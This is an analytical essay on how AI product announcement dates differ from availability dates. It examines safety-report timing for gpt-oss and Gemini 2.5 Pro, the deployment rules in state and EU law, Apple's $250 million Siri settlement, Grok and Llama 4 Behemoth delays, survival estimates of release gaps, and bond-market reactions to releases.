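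OpenAI ran more tests after that. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes adding the two Chinese models to the comparisons partway through the process. Qwen3 Thinking, one of the two, came out only in late July, so OpenAI did some of this testing in the two weeks before it released the gpt-oss models.

These late tests changed the case for releasing the model. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give people dangerous biological abilities that they couldn't already get from other open models. SecureBio had found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an older DeepSeek model, but OpenAI found no significant advance over the new Chinese models. Gpt-oss looked safer by this measure after the wait partly because competitors had released stronger models in the meantime. OpenAI's comparison may have overstated the added risk, because OpenAI did not fine-tune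 the Chinese models in the same way.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test built from unpublished procedures.

OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, according to METR (2025). That is close to three weeks, about as long as the second postponement, but METR does not give dates that would show whether the review took place during that delay. The reviewers first saw results for a different model, o4-mini, and OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss in light of their advice. Much of the review probably came before the postponement, since SecureBio had finished with gpt-oss by mid-July.

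Whenever the testing happened, its 14-day limit shows how a schedule can restrict testing, because it ruled out a better test that would have taken two months. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but didn't share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one passage from its account at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

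Altman's explanation is believable because the tests covered the risks he mentioned and some of the tests took place during the delay. OpenAI may also have used the time to improve the model or prepare the launch. The release of Kimi K2 that week would have given OpenAI a reason to do so, but no published evidence shows that it did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: public use before the model card

A preview label can also affect when a company publishes its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, where it usually reports safety tests. Within days it had given the model to all free users of the Gemini app, saying it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap".

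On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Google had already run safety tests, Doshi said, and would publish them when the model was ready for production. Fortune (2025) reported six days later that the missing card broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. PauseAI, a campaign group, compiled a timeline of what followed:

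| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the experimental model | 0 |
| 16 April | Google relabels it a "preview" and publishes a model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds detailed test results and mentions unnamed outside testers | 34 |

PauseAI considers the experimental and preview models essentially the same. If they are, the card became due under Google's policy because the label changed, although the public had already been using the model for three weeks.

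On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the 2024 summit. PauseAI published their letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards". They argued that calling a model "experimental" did not excuse a company from its safety obligations when anyone could use the model.

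Google said it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that Gemini 2.5, like the company's other models, went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google also said it gave the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March. The institute's findings could therefore have influenced later versions, but not the decision to release the first one to the public.

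The letter's case is stronger on disclosure than on testing. The commitments required companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise. The commitments also required companies to explain whether and how outsiders, such as governments, had taken part, but Google named its outside testers only after TIME asked, five months after the release. In April, Google published detailed results and reported significant improvements in hacking and other areas, though not to a level it considered dangerous, and users would have had good reason to want that information in March.

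Like Google, OpenAI and xAI were late to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025. xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter, more than a month after that model's release.

### Which date triggers legal duties

In 2025, the timing of safety reports depended mostly on voluntary promises. Two American states have since placed legal requirements on that timing for developers of frontier models, which their laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

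California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. To "deploy" means to let a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is to let the third party develop or evaluate the model.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition, exclusion and deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model have no such duties. A cloud company that resells a model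 therefore does not need to write its own report.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for a general-purpose model begin when the developer places it on the market, a term from product law that means making it available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point.

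None of these definitions mentions an announcement, general availability or a preview label. Applied to the stages of a typical release, they would probably work like this:

| Stage | "Deploy" in California and New York | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or waitlist, with nobody admitted | No | No |
| First users admitted from a waitlist | Yes | Yes, if the company supplies users in the EU |
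| Partners mainly evaluating the model | No | Probably not |
| Partners using the model in their own work | Yes | Yes, if the company supplies partners in the EU |
| Public preview | Yes | Yes, if available in the EU |

A company could collect a million names on a waitlist without having to provide a report, but it would have to provide one when it admitted the first customers, even if most people had to wait another three months.

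Partner previews are the hardest to classify because the answer depends on their main purpose. The roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 in June 2026 were customers, so OpenAI's Californian report was probably due on the first day of the preview rather than 13 days later. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its system card came out. The exclusion applied if they were mainly evaluating the model, but if they were mainly fixing their own software, the report was arguably due when they started. A programme like Sora's, which could serve both testing and publicity, would raise the same problem.

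The state laws are easier to apply to public previews. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on it by 25 March, because the laws' definition of "deploy" has no exception for experimental models. The report would also have had to state how far outside evaluators were involved, which was the main point of the British parliamentarians' complaint. It might not have fully satisfied them, since the laws require summaries of risk assessments but do not expressly require the evaluators' names.

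A company can still publish impressive results months before it has to publish a safety report. Under these rules, OpenAI could have presented o3's scores in December 2024 and waited until April to report on the model's risks. A company would never have to publish a transparency report for models it uses only internally, such as those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026.

Some duties apply before a model is released. Both states require large developers to send officials regular, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule applies whether or not a model has been deployed, so it could cover an announcement that a model is safe or too dangerous to release. In the EU, a developer must notify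 the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, which can happen well before its release.

None of the three laws sets a minimum testing time or expressly requires a developer to publish how many days its testers had. In California, a developer that gave outside evaluators three days could meet the deadline by accurately summarizing what the evaluators did.

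## What missed dates cost the company that announced them

A release date is easier to believe if missing it would cost the company money. Apple, xAI and Meta each promised or previewed an AI product that was released late or not at all. Of the three, only Apple has agreed to compensate customers, largely because it was using the promise to sell a phone.

### Apple's personalised Siri: at least 826 days

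On 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple showed a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The new Siri would draw on a user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and take actions across apps. In the demonstration, according to Information Age, a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri found the details in messages and emails.

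Apple advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September without them. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features, saying only that they would arrive "in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. It also withdrew a commercial for them, featuring the actor Bella Ramsey, that had been running for months.

In January 2026 Apple said that Google's Gemini models would power the new Siri. Apple began releasing the new Siri as "Siri AI" with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (Apple, 2026). That was 826 days after the first demonstration and two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale. Two years is a large part of the time many people keep a phone.

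Even then, users had to join a waitlist and own an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), so the gap to general availability is at least 826 days. Holt (2026) reported in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* that Apple was still working out availability in the EU and China. In November, MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple was testing daily limits on free use of Siri AI, with paid upgrades for people who wanted more.

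### The "Available Now" banner

The National Advertising Division, which had earlier looked into Google's Gemini video, also examined Apple's advertising (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of features such as image generation and ChatGPT integration. The division found that readers would reasonably expect all of these features to be available when the iPhone 16 launched, but Apple released them in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. Apple had footnotes about this, but the division found them neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim.

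The new Siri features appeared under the same banner. During the inquiry, Apple told the division that these features would be delayed, changed its promotional material and permanently withdrew a video called "More Personal Siri". The division therefore did not review the Siri claims. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but said it would follow the recommendations.

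The division can't fine anyone, but its findings can still cost a company money. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that iPhone buyers quoted the findings in a lawsuit against Apple. In their summary of the complaint, the buyers' lawyers wrote that the division had found the banner misleading about Siri, although Siri was the one part of the advertising it had declined to review.

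### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the postponement. He argued that Apple had used nonexistent features to "convince consumers to upgrade at a premium price" and to set itself apart from companies that seemed to be winning the AI race, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*. The court later combined the case with seven similar ones.

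Apple replied that it had said from the start the features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than 20 others, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. The two sides reached an outline agreement in December 2025 and filed the terms on 5 May 2026.

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple pays $250 million and admits no wrongdoing. The agreement covers US residents who bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. Claimants must confirm that they expected a Siri feature and did not receive it. The standard payment is $25 per phone, which rises to as much as $95 if few people claim and falls if many do. If the settlement becomes final, Apple gets none of the money back, even if few people claim.

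The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. Buyers have until 21 December to claim, and the final hearing is on 24 February 2027 (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). The buyers' lawyers expect claimants to receive about $61 or more per phone. If the court grants the lawyers the $70 million they planned to request, roughly $174 million will be left for claimants, enough to pay $61 on about 2.8 million phones. The lawyers therefore seem to expect claims for fewer than 8% of the phones covered.

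### Comparing the settlement with the sales

The $61 comes from a survey that the buyers' lawyers commissioned. Researchers estimated what people would pay for the same iPhone with "Basic Siri" and with "an AI Enhanced Siri", and put the difference at 5.5% of the price. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, Hart and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 37,078,131 phones with an average price of about $1,110, which gave a maximum of $2.26 billion in damages.

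| Apple's $250 million compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The buyers' estimate of maximum damages | $2.26 billion | 11% |
| Sales of the phones covered | about $41 billion | 0.6% |
| Apple's total revenue in fiscal 2025 | $416 billion | 0.06% |

The last comparison comes from IBTimes UK. At that rate, Apple earns $250 million in a little over five hours.

The settlement comes to $6.74 per phone covered. If the survey was right, Apple charged each buyer about $61 extra for the missing Siri and is giving back about a ninth of it. That estimate may well be too high, since the survey priced a feature that never arrives rather than one that arrives late. But even if the advertising had no effect on prices, it could have paid for itself through extra sales. If Apple made a profit of $400 on each phone, it would have needed 625,000 extra sales to pay for the settlement, or 1.7% of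 the phones covered.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many extra phones the promise sold. The complaint cites Morgan Stanley survey data in which prospective buyers wanted the upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature, which suggests the promise sold some. The $250 million also leaves out Apple's own legal fees, the withdrawn advertising and some loss of trust.

Apple also argued that any damages would disappear once it delivered the features, a defence no court has tested in this case. In 2013 a federal court in California refused to let buyers of a Hewlett-Packard product sue as a group, because a software update had given them "just what they paid for". If the Siri case had still been running in September 2026, Apple could have pointed to a released product. But a judge might not have accepted that buyers got what they had paid for if the assistant came two years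 late, when they may have sold their phones.

### The shareholders' case

The settlement does not cover Apple's investors. South Korea's National Pension Service leads a separate suit on behalf of people who bought Apple shares between 3 May 2024 and 1 May 2025. The fund accuses Apple of misstating how long the new Siri would take and of overstating its business prospects as a result. *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the fund puts investors' losses in the billions.

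In February 2026 Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case. It called the claim that fraud had caused "temporary price drops" a "massive and unsupported leap", according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). The suit also concerns Apple's App Store, so in July the judge paused it until the Supreme Court rules in a related dispute between Apple and Epic Games. Kessler Topaz's *Apple Inc. (NASDAQ: AAPL) Securities Fraud Class Action* lists the next status conference for 2 February 2027.

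The investors' case could cost Apple much more than the buyers' case, or it could cost nothing. The buyers say the promised Siri persuaded people to buy iPhones, while the investors say its absence hurt sales. Both could be right if the advertising worked until customers learned of the delay.

### Elon Musk's dates for Grok

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, often predicts when the company will release its Grok models, usually on X. The table compares his best-known forecasts with what happened.

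| Model | Musk's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024: by the end of 2024 | Released 17 February 2025, 48 days late |
| Grok 3.5 | Late April 2025: a test version for subscribers "next week" | Never released under that name; Grok 4 followed on 9 July |
| Grok 4 | Late June 2025: just after 4 July | Released 9 July 2025, on time |
| Grok 5 | August 2025: before the end of 2025 | Missed |
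| Grok 5 | November 2025: first quarter of 2026 | Missed; still unreleased in November 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 10 November 2026: better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Open until 10 February 2027 |

The last forecast comes from International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Unlike the others, it is about how good Grok 5 will be, so xAI could release the model in time and Musk could still be wrong.

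Musk missed four of the five dates that have passed. The one he met was less than two weeks away when he gave it, but he missed the Grok 3.5 date, which was equally close. He hedged the first forecast, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 that Grok 3 would arrive that year "if we're lucky".

These misses had no obvious financial cost. On 6 January 2026, six days after the first date for Grok 5 had passed, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought, and mentioned that Grok 5 was still in training. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, took over xAI the following month. It seems more likely that investors had never relied on the dates than that they asked for better terms because of the delays.

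Subscribers also lost little. Someone who paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, xAI's subscription, to try Grok 3.5 could cancel when it didn't appear. The missed dates probably did the most damage to Musk's credibility. His latest prediction, even if it turns out to be right, gave a customer choosing between AI models in November 2026 little reason to wait for Grok 5.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta said Behemoth was still in training but called it one of the world's smartest language models. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4.5, 68.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 64.7% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

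Meta left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale and had scored 78.0%. Outsiders couldn't check Behemoth's score because they had no access to the model.

In May The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta had moved its internal target for releasing Behemoth from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Staff doubted that the model had improved enough to justify releasing it. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that the leaders of its new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning it. A Meta spokesperson said only that the company had never released everything it developed and would keep training both open and closed models.

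Meta has not released Behemoth, so its gap is censored. The gap had passed 600 days by the end of November 2026. Meta had given no public release date, so strictly it never missed one, though most readers of a preview with comparative scores would have expected a release.

After falling behind, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It did this because its models were weak, and it would have had much the same reason to spend the money if it had never mentioned Behemoth. Developers who had planned to use Behemoth lost some time, but they had no payments to Meta to recover.

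### Why phone buyers have a stronger claim

The buyers in the Apple case could show that they had paid about $1,110 at once for a product that lacked an advertised feature, and a court could estimate how much of the price was for that feature. A person waiting for a free model has paid nothing, so there is no overpayment to measure.

Subscriptions fall in between. If the promise of a better voice made ChatGPT Plus worth 5.5% more to a subscriber, the same share as in the iPhone survey, that would be $1.10 a month on a $20 subscription, or about $5 over the 134 days people waited for GPT-4o's voice. Subscribers could also cancel at any time, and could use the other features in the meantime. A lawyer could still bring one case for millions of subscribers, but the sum would be small and it would be hard to show that people had subscribed because of the promise.

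The wording also matters, because anyone can check whether "Available Now" is true when it is announced, while "before the end of this year" is a forecast that can be honest and still turn out to be wrong. Someone suing over a forecast would usually have to show that the speaker didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it, which normally requires internal documents.

US regulators have also focused on what products can do at the time of sale. Loeb & Loeb describe eight cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission over AI products, and none is about a late release. In one, Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate, but tests found it was 53% accurate.

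Investors can sue even if a product is free, because their loss comes from a fall in the share price. That gives listed companies such as Meta some reason to be careful about what they promise. But investors must show that a false statement caused their loss, and AI companies' share prices move for many other reasons.

A promise attached to a device therefore deserves somewhat more belief than a promise of a future chatbot model, but the $250 million makes the difference look larger than it is. Apple had about $41 billion of sales exposed to a lawsuit and still missed its date by a wide margin. It may have sincerely expected to deliver, since the case ended before a court could decide what its managers knew. A buyer is safest paying only for what the phone can do on the day of purchase. The promise would be much more credible if the company offered a full refund for missing a stated date,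 because being late would then cost it close to the price of the phone instead of $6.74.

For free and subscription models, a company's record is a better guide to whether it will meet a date than the threat of legal action. OpenAI's promise to release Sora by the end of 2024 had little legal force, but OpenAI released it three weeks before the deadline. A business that needs a model by a certain date can write the date, and a penalty for missing it, into its contract. If the supplier refuses, that is some evidence that the date isn't firm.

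## Whether announcement dates or availability dates better measure the race

OpenAI's o3 came before DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro by announcement date, but after all three by availability date. A study that ranks these four models by date will therefore put OpenAI first or last, depending on which date it uses.

Finishing order isn't the same as race intensity, though. Suppose a company plans to act on day P, brings the date forward by r days because of a rival, and loses e days to other causes, such as a shortage of chips. Outsiders see only

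observed date = P − r + e

The observed date alone is not enough to work out how much pressure came from rivals. That requires evidence about the original plan, such as the reporting by Kahn and colleagues on why OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. Without such evidence, the more useful date is the one that shifts a lot in response to rivals and little for other reasons.

### What each date can reveal

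A company worried about a rival's plans can reschedule an announcement within days, more easily than it can move a release. An announcement requires a model that works well enough to demonstrate, but not the chips, safeguards and support staff to serve millions of people. Unlike a list of releases, a list of announcements also includes models that never reached customers, such as Llama 4 Behemoth.

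But funding rounds, annual conferences and recruitment can shift the date of an announcement just as easily, and a company loses little by announcing something it can't yet deliver. A date close to a rival's launch can also be a coincidence. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* lists the dates of major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sixteen of those dates were in 2025, and 89 days of that year were within three days of at least one of them. A company that picked its dates at random would have landed that close to a major release about a quarter of the time.

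Availability dates are harder to fake than announcement dates. A company that releases a model has to serve customers with chips that it could have used for research, and anyone can then test its claims, as Epoch AI did with o3 within two days of its release. Availability is also when customers can switch from a rival's model, so it is when competition starts to affect revenue.

Availability dates can be a poor measure because e can be large. OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity delayed Sora, and Europeans waited longer for it than Americans did. In 2026, the US government's requests accounted for at least part of the 13-day gap for GPT-5.6, and its export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. None of these delays is evidence that the companies felt less pressure from rivals. A company in a hurry may also keep its planned release date but cut testing or features, and then the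 date doesn't reflect the pressure at all.

### o3 and its three rivals

DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google each let customers use their model on the day they announced it, so only o3 has different announcement and availability dates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), a study of bond markets, gives the dates of the rivals' first public versions.

| Rival model | Rival available | o3 by announcement (20 December 2024) | o3 by availability (16 April 2025) |
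|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 31 days ahead | 86 days behind |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 66 days ahead | 51 days behind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first public version | 25 March 2025 | 95 days ahead | 22 days behind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated by its finished version | 17 June 2025 | 179 days ahead | 62 days ahead |

The four models form six pairs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated to March, switching from announcement dates to availability dates reverses the order of the three pairs that include o3 and leaves the other three unchanged.

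The last row dates Gemini 2.5 Pro's availability from 17 June, when, according to Epoch AI's data, Google first offered it without an "experimental" or "preview" label. With o3's dates unchanged, OpenAI then beats Google on both dates, and only two of the six pairs are reversals. The result depends on whether a model counts as available when anyone can use it but Google still calls it unfinished.

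March is the right date for someone who wanted to chat with the model or try it in a program. A business that couldn't risk having the model change or disappear at short notice had good reason to wait until June. Either date is defensible if the same rule applies to every company. Dating Google's model by its general-availability label and OpenAI's by when people could first use it would give o3 a 62-day lead, mostly because Google was more cautious with its labels. The June date also refers to a slightly different version of the model, which Epoch AI lists separately.

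The order of the dates is weak evidence of which model was better. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The released o3 scores 147.3 and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146.7, each with an uncertainty range of about ten points, so the two were roughly equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached customers 51 days before o3, scores 142.0. If the race is about capability, a date is useful only alongside the model's capability at that date.

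### Averaging gaps when some products never ship

The obvious way to find a typical gap is to average the gaps that have ended, but this leaves out products that never ship.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which can be applied to AI products as follows. Let n be the number of products still waiting just before a given day, and d the number that become available on it. On each day when something becomes available, multiply the share still waiting by

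(n − d) / n

An unreleased product counts towards n until the last day it was known to be unavailable, then drops out without changing the share.

The table applies this to nine products that companies have announced since December 2023 but could not offer to everyone the same day. A plus sign marks a censored gap. Siri's runs to 14 September 2026, when Apple released the new version with a waitlist, and the other two censored gaps run to 30 November 2026.

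| Product | Announced | Gap in days | n | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | 13 | 9 | 89% |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 64 | 8 | 78% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 117 | 7 | 67% |
| GPT-4o voice | May 2024 | 134 | 6 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 237+ | 5 | 56% |
| Sora | February 2024 | 298 | 4 | 42% |
| Project Astra's camera, in Gemini Live | May 2024 | 337 | 3 | 28% |
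| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 604+ | 2 | 28% |
| Apple's personalised Siri | June 2024 | 826+ | 1 | 28% |

The six completed gaps have a mean of 160.5 days and a median of 125.5. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median wait is 298 days, more than twice the median of the completed gaps.

The estimate has no ordinary mean because the share still waiting never reaches zero. A common substitute counts every wait longer than some limit as equal to that limit. With a limit of 600 days, the average wait is 291 days. None of the completed gaps reaches 600 days, so their mean remains 160.5 days.

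Nine products are too few for a precise answer. The usual 95% interval for the share of products still not generally available after day 298 runs from about 8% to 76%. Adding Microsoft's Bing Chat (86 days) and the largest GPT-2 (264 days) lowers the median to 264 days. The nine are also not typical, because customers can use most AI models on the day they are announced, so the figures only describe how long the wait lasts when there is one.

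The method assumes that products that drop out are as likely to be released as those that stay in. That is doubtful for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. If we assume Mythos Preview will never ship, the share released by day 337 falls from 72% to 67%, but the median stays at 298 days.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as the same product. OpenAI never released the system behind o3's December scores or the Sora model it showed in February 2024. If both gaps are treated as censored, the estimated share of models still awaiting release never falls below 53%, so the median wait can't be estimated. The definition of "the same product" affects the result more than the statistical method does.

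### Why recent gaps look short

Suppose half of all preannounced products take 30 days to arrive and half take 300, so the average gap is 165 days. Among products announced 60 days ago, only the quick ones have arrived, and the average completed gap is 30 days. Someone comparing that figure with the average for older products would wrongly conclude that companies had become much faster.

Averaging only completed gaps can exaggerate a fall in the delay, because it leaves out products that are not yet generally available. Among the nine products in the table, the four completed gaps from 2024 announcements average 221.5 days, while the only completed gap from 2026, for GPT-5.6, is 13 days. That looks like a 94% fall, but it excludes the other 2026 product, Mythos Preview, which had already gone 237 days without becoming generally available.

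A fairer comparison includes only products announced at least 120 days before the count, and counts how many became available within 120 days of their announcement. One of the five from 2024 (o3) and one of the two from 2026 (GPT-5.6) did. That is too little evidence to say whether gaps are getting shorter.

### The dates in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Each entry has a "publication date", which Epoch AI defines as the date of a model's publication, announcement or release. A model can enter the database without being released, because Epoch AI's listed criteria require reliable documentation and proof that the model was trained, but not public access. The database marks such models "Unreleased", including Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026.

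The data behind Epoch AI's capability scores include a second date, for the release of each version of a model. For o3, the two dates are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, which give the correct gap of 117 days. But the same calculation gives 191 days for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was an update to a model already on sale, and minus six days for Kimi K2.5, because its publication date is later than its release date. Anyone who used these dates to measure waiting times would have to check each model by hand.

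Epoch AI used release dates to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best available model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six under a stricter test of catching up. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

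The choice of date matters because the 117-day gap between o3's announcement and its release is longer than the average lag of open models, which is three months. Dating o3 from its announcement could have added up to 117 days to the lag of an open model that couldn't yet match it. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the average lag may be too low, partly because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

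### Bond markets and AI releases

Investors have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so either expectation should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi test this idea with the yields of US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.

The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. They added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, and repeated this with 15 days on each side. They compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

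Yields fell around the releases instead of rising, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a movement as large as that in the 15-day version would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For the 30-day version the figure is 13%, which is not strong evidence.

This test uses random dates, which treats releases as unrelated to one another, but companies may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that allows for such reactions, and the chance figure for the 15-day version rose to 8%. The second test also had to leave out the releases after early July 2025, so the result may be weaker partly because it covers fewer releases.

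Björkegren extended the study to 47 models, including 23 with open weights, and used windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release. By the end of the window, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Across all the models, the effect was close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases is hard to explain if investors were reacting only to how fast AI was improving, because both kinds of model use similar technology.

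### The dates in the bond studies

Andrews and Farboodi set out to use release dates, and Björkegren describes using the date of announcement on each company's website. In practice both lists are mixed. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's chatbot Bard to 6 February 2023, when Google announced it but the public couldn't yet use it. Björkegren dates o3 to its release in April 2025, not its announcement in December. For three other models the studies disagree by weeks:

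| Model | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1.5 | 15 May 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 48 days |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 (preview version) | 5 December 2024 (full version) | 84 days |
| Gemini 2.0 | 30 January 2025 | 11 December 2024 | 50 days |

These differences are so large that the 15-day windows around the two dates don't overlap for any of the three models. For Grok 1.5, the studies covered entirely different weeks of market news. They still found similar falls for closed models, so the result probably doesn't depend on these few dates.

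Neither study can show whether investors respond more to announcements or to availability, because for most of the models the two happened on the same day. o3 would have been a useful test, but Andrews and Farboodi left it out, and Björkegren's window opened long after the December announcement. A window around that announcement wouldn't have settled much either, because four other models on Björkegren's list came out within 15 trading days of it, and it would be hard to tell which model had moved the market.

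In Andrews and Farboodi's sample, yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, since outside testers had some of the models early. Björkegren gives a small example from a betting market on GPT-5's release, where the odds began to move four days before the launch. If leaks explain the early fall in yields, investors were reacting before either the announcement or the availability date.

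### What a reaction on announcement day shows

When a company's shares jump on the day it announces a model, investors have probably learned something that they think affects its profits. The jump doesn't show that the announcement was accurate. Alphabet's shares rose the day after Google announced Gemini, before the public could use the largest version. The jump also doesn't show that rivals changed their plans, which a measure of race intensity needs to capture.

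For a preannounced product, a comparison of two days can be more informative than either day alone. Suppose a product that investors hadn't expected would add V to a company's value if it shipped. After the announcement they think it will ship with probability p. The company's value should then rise by p·V on the day of the announcement and by the remaining (1 − p)·V on the day of release. If A and R are the two rises,

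p = A / (A + R)

If a company's market value rose by $30 billion on the announcement and another $10 billion on the release, that would mean investors had been 75% sure the product would be released. If they had been completely sure, the release would not have moved the share price, even if it mattered a lot to customers. A flat share price on release day is therefore weak evidence that availability is unimportant. This calculation assumes that investors learn nothing new about the product's quality between the two dates, which was clearly untrue of o3.

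Investors can also be slow to react to a release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but shares in the chipmaker Nvidia didn't have the big fall that commentators blamed on it until 27 January. A study of 20 January alone would have missed the reaction, but extending it to the whole week would have picked up other news. Across their 30 release dates, Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

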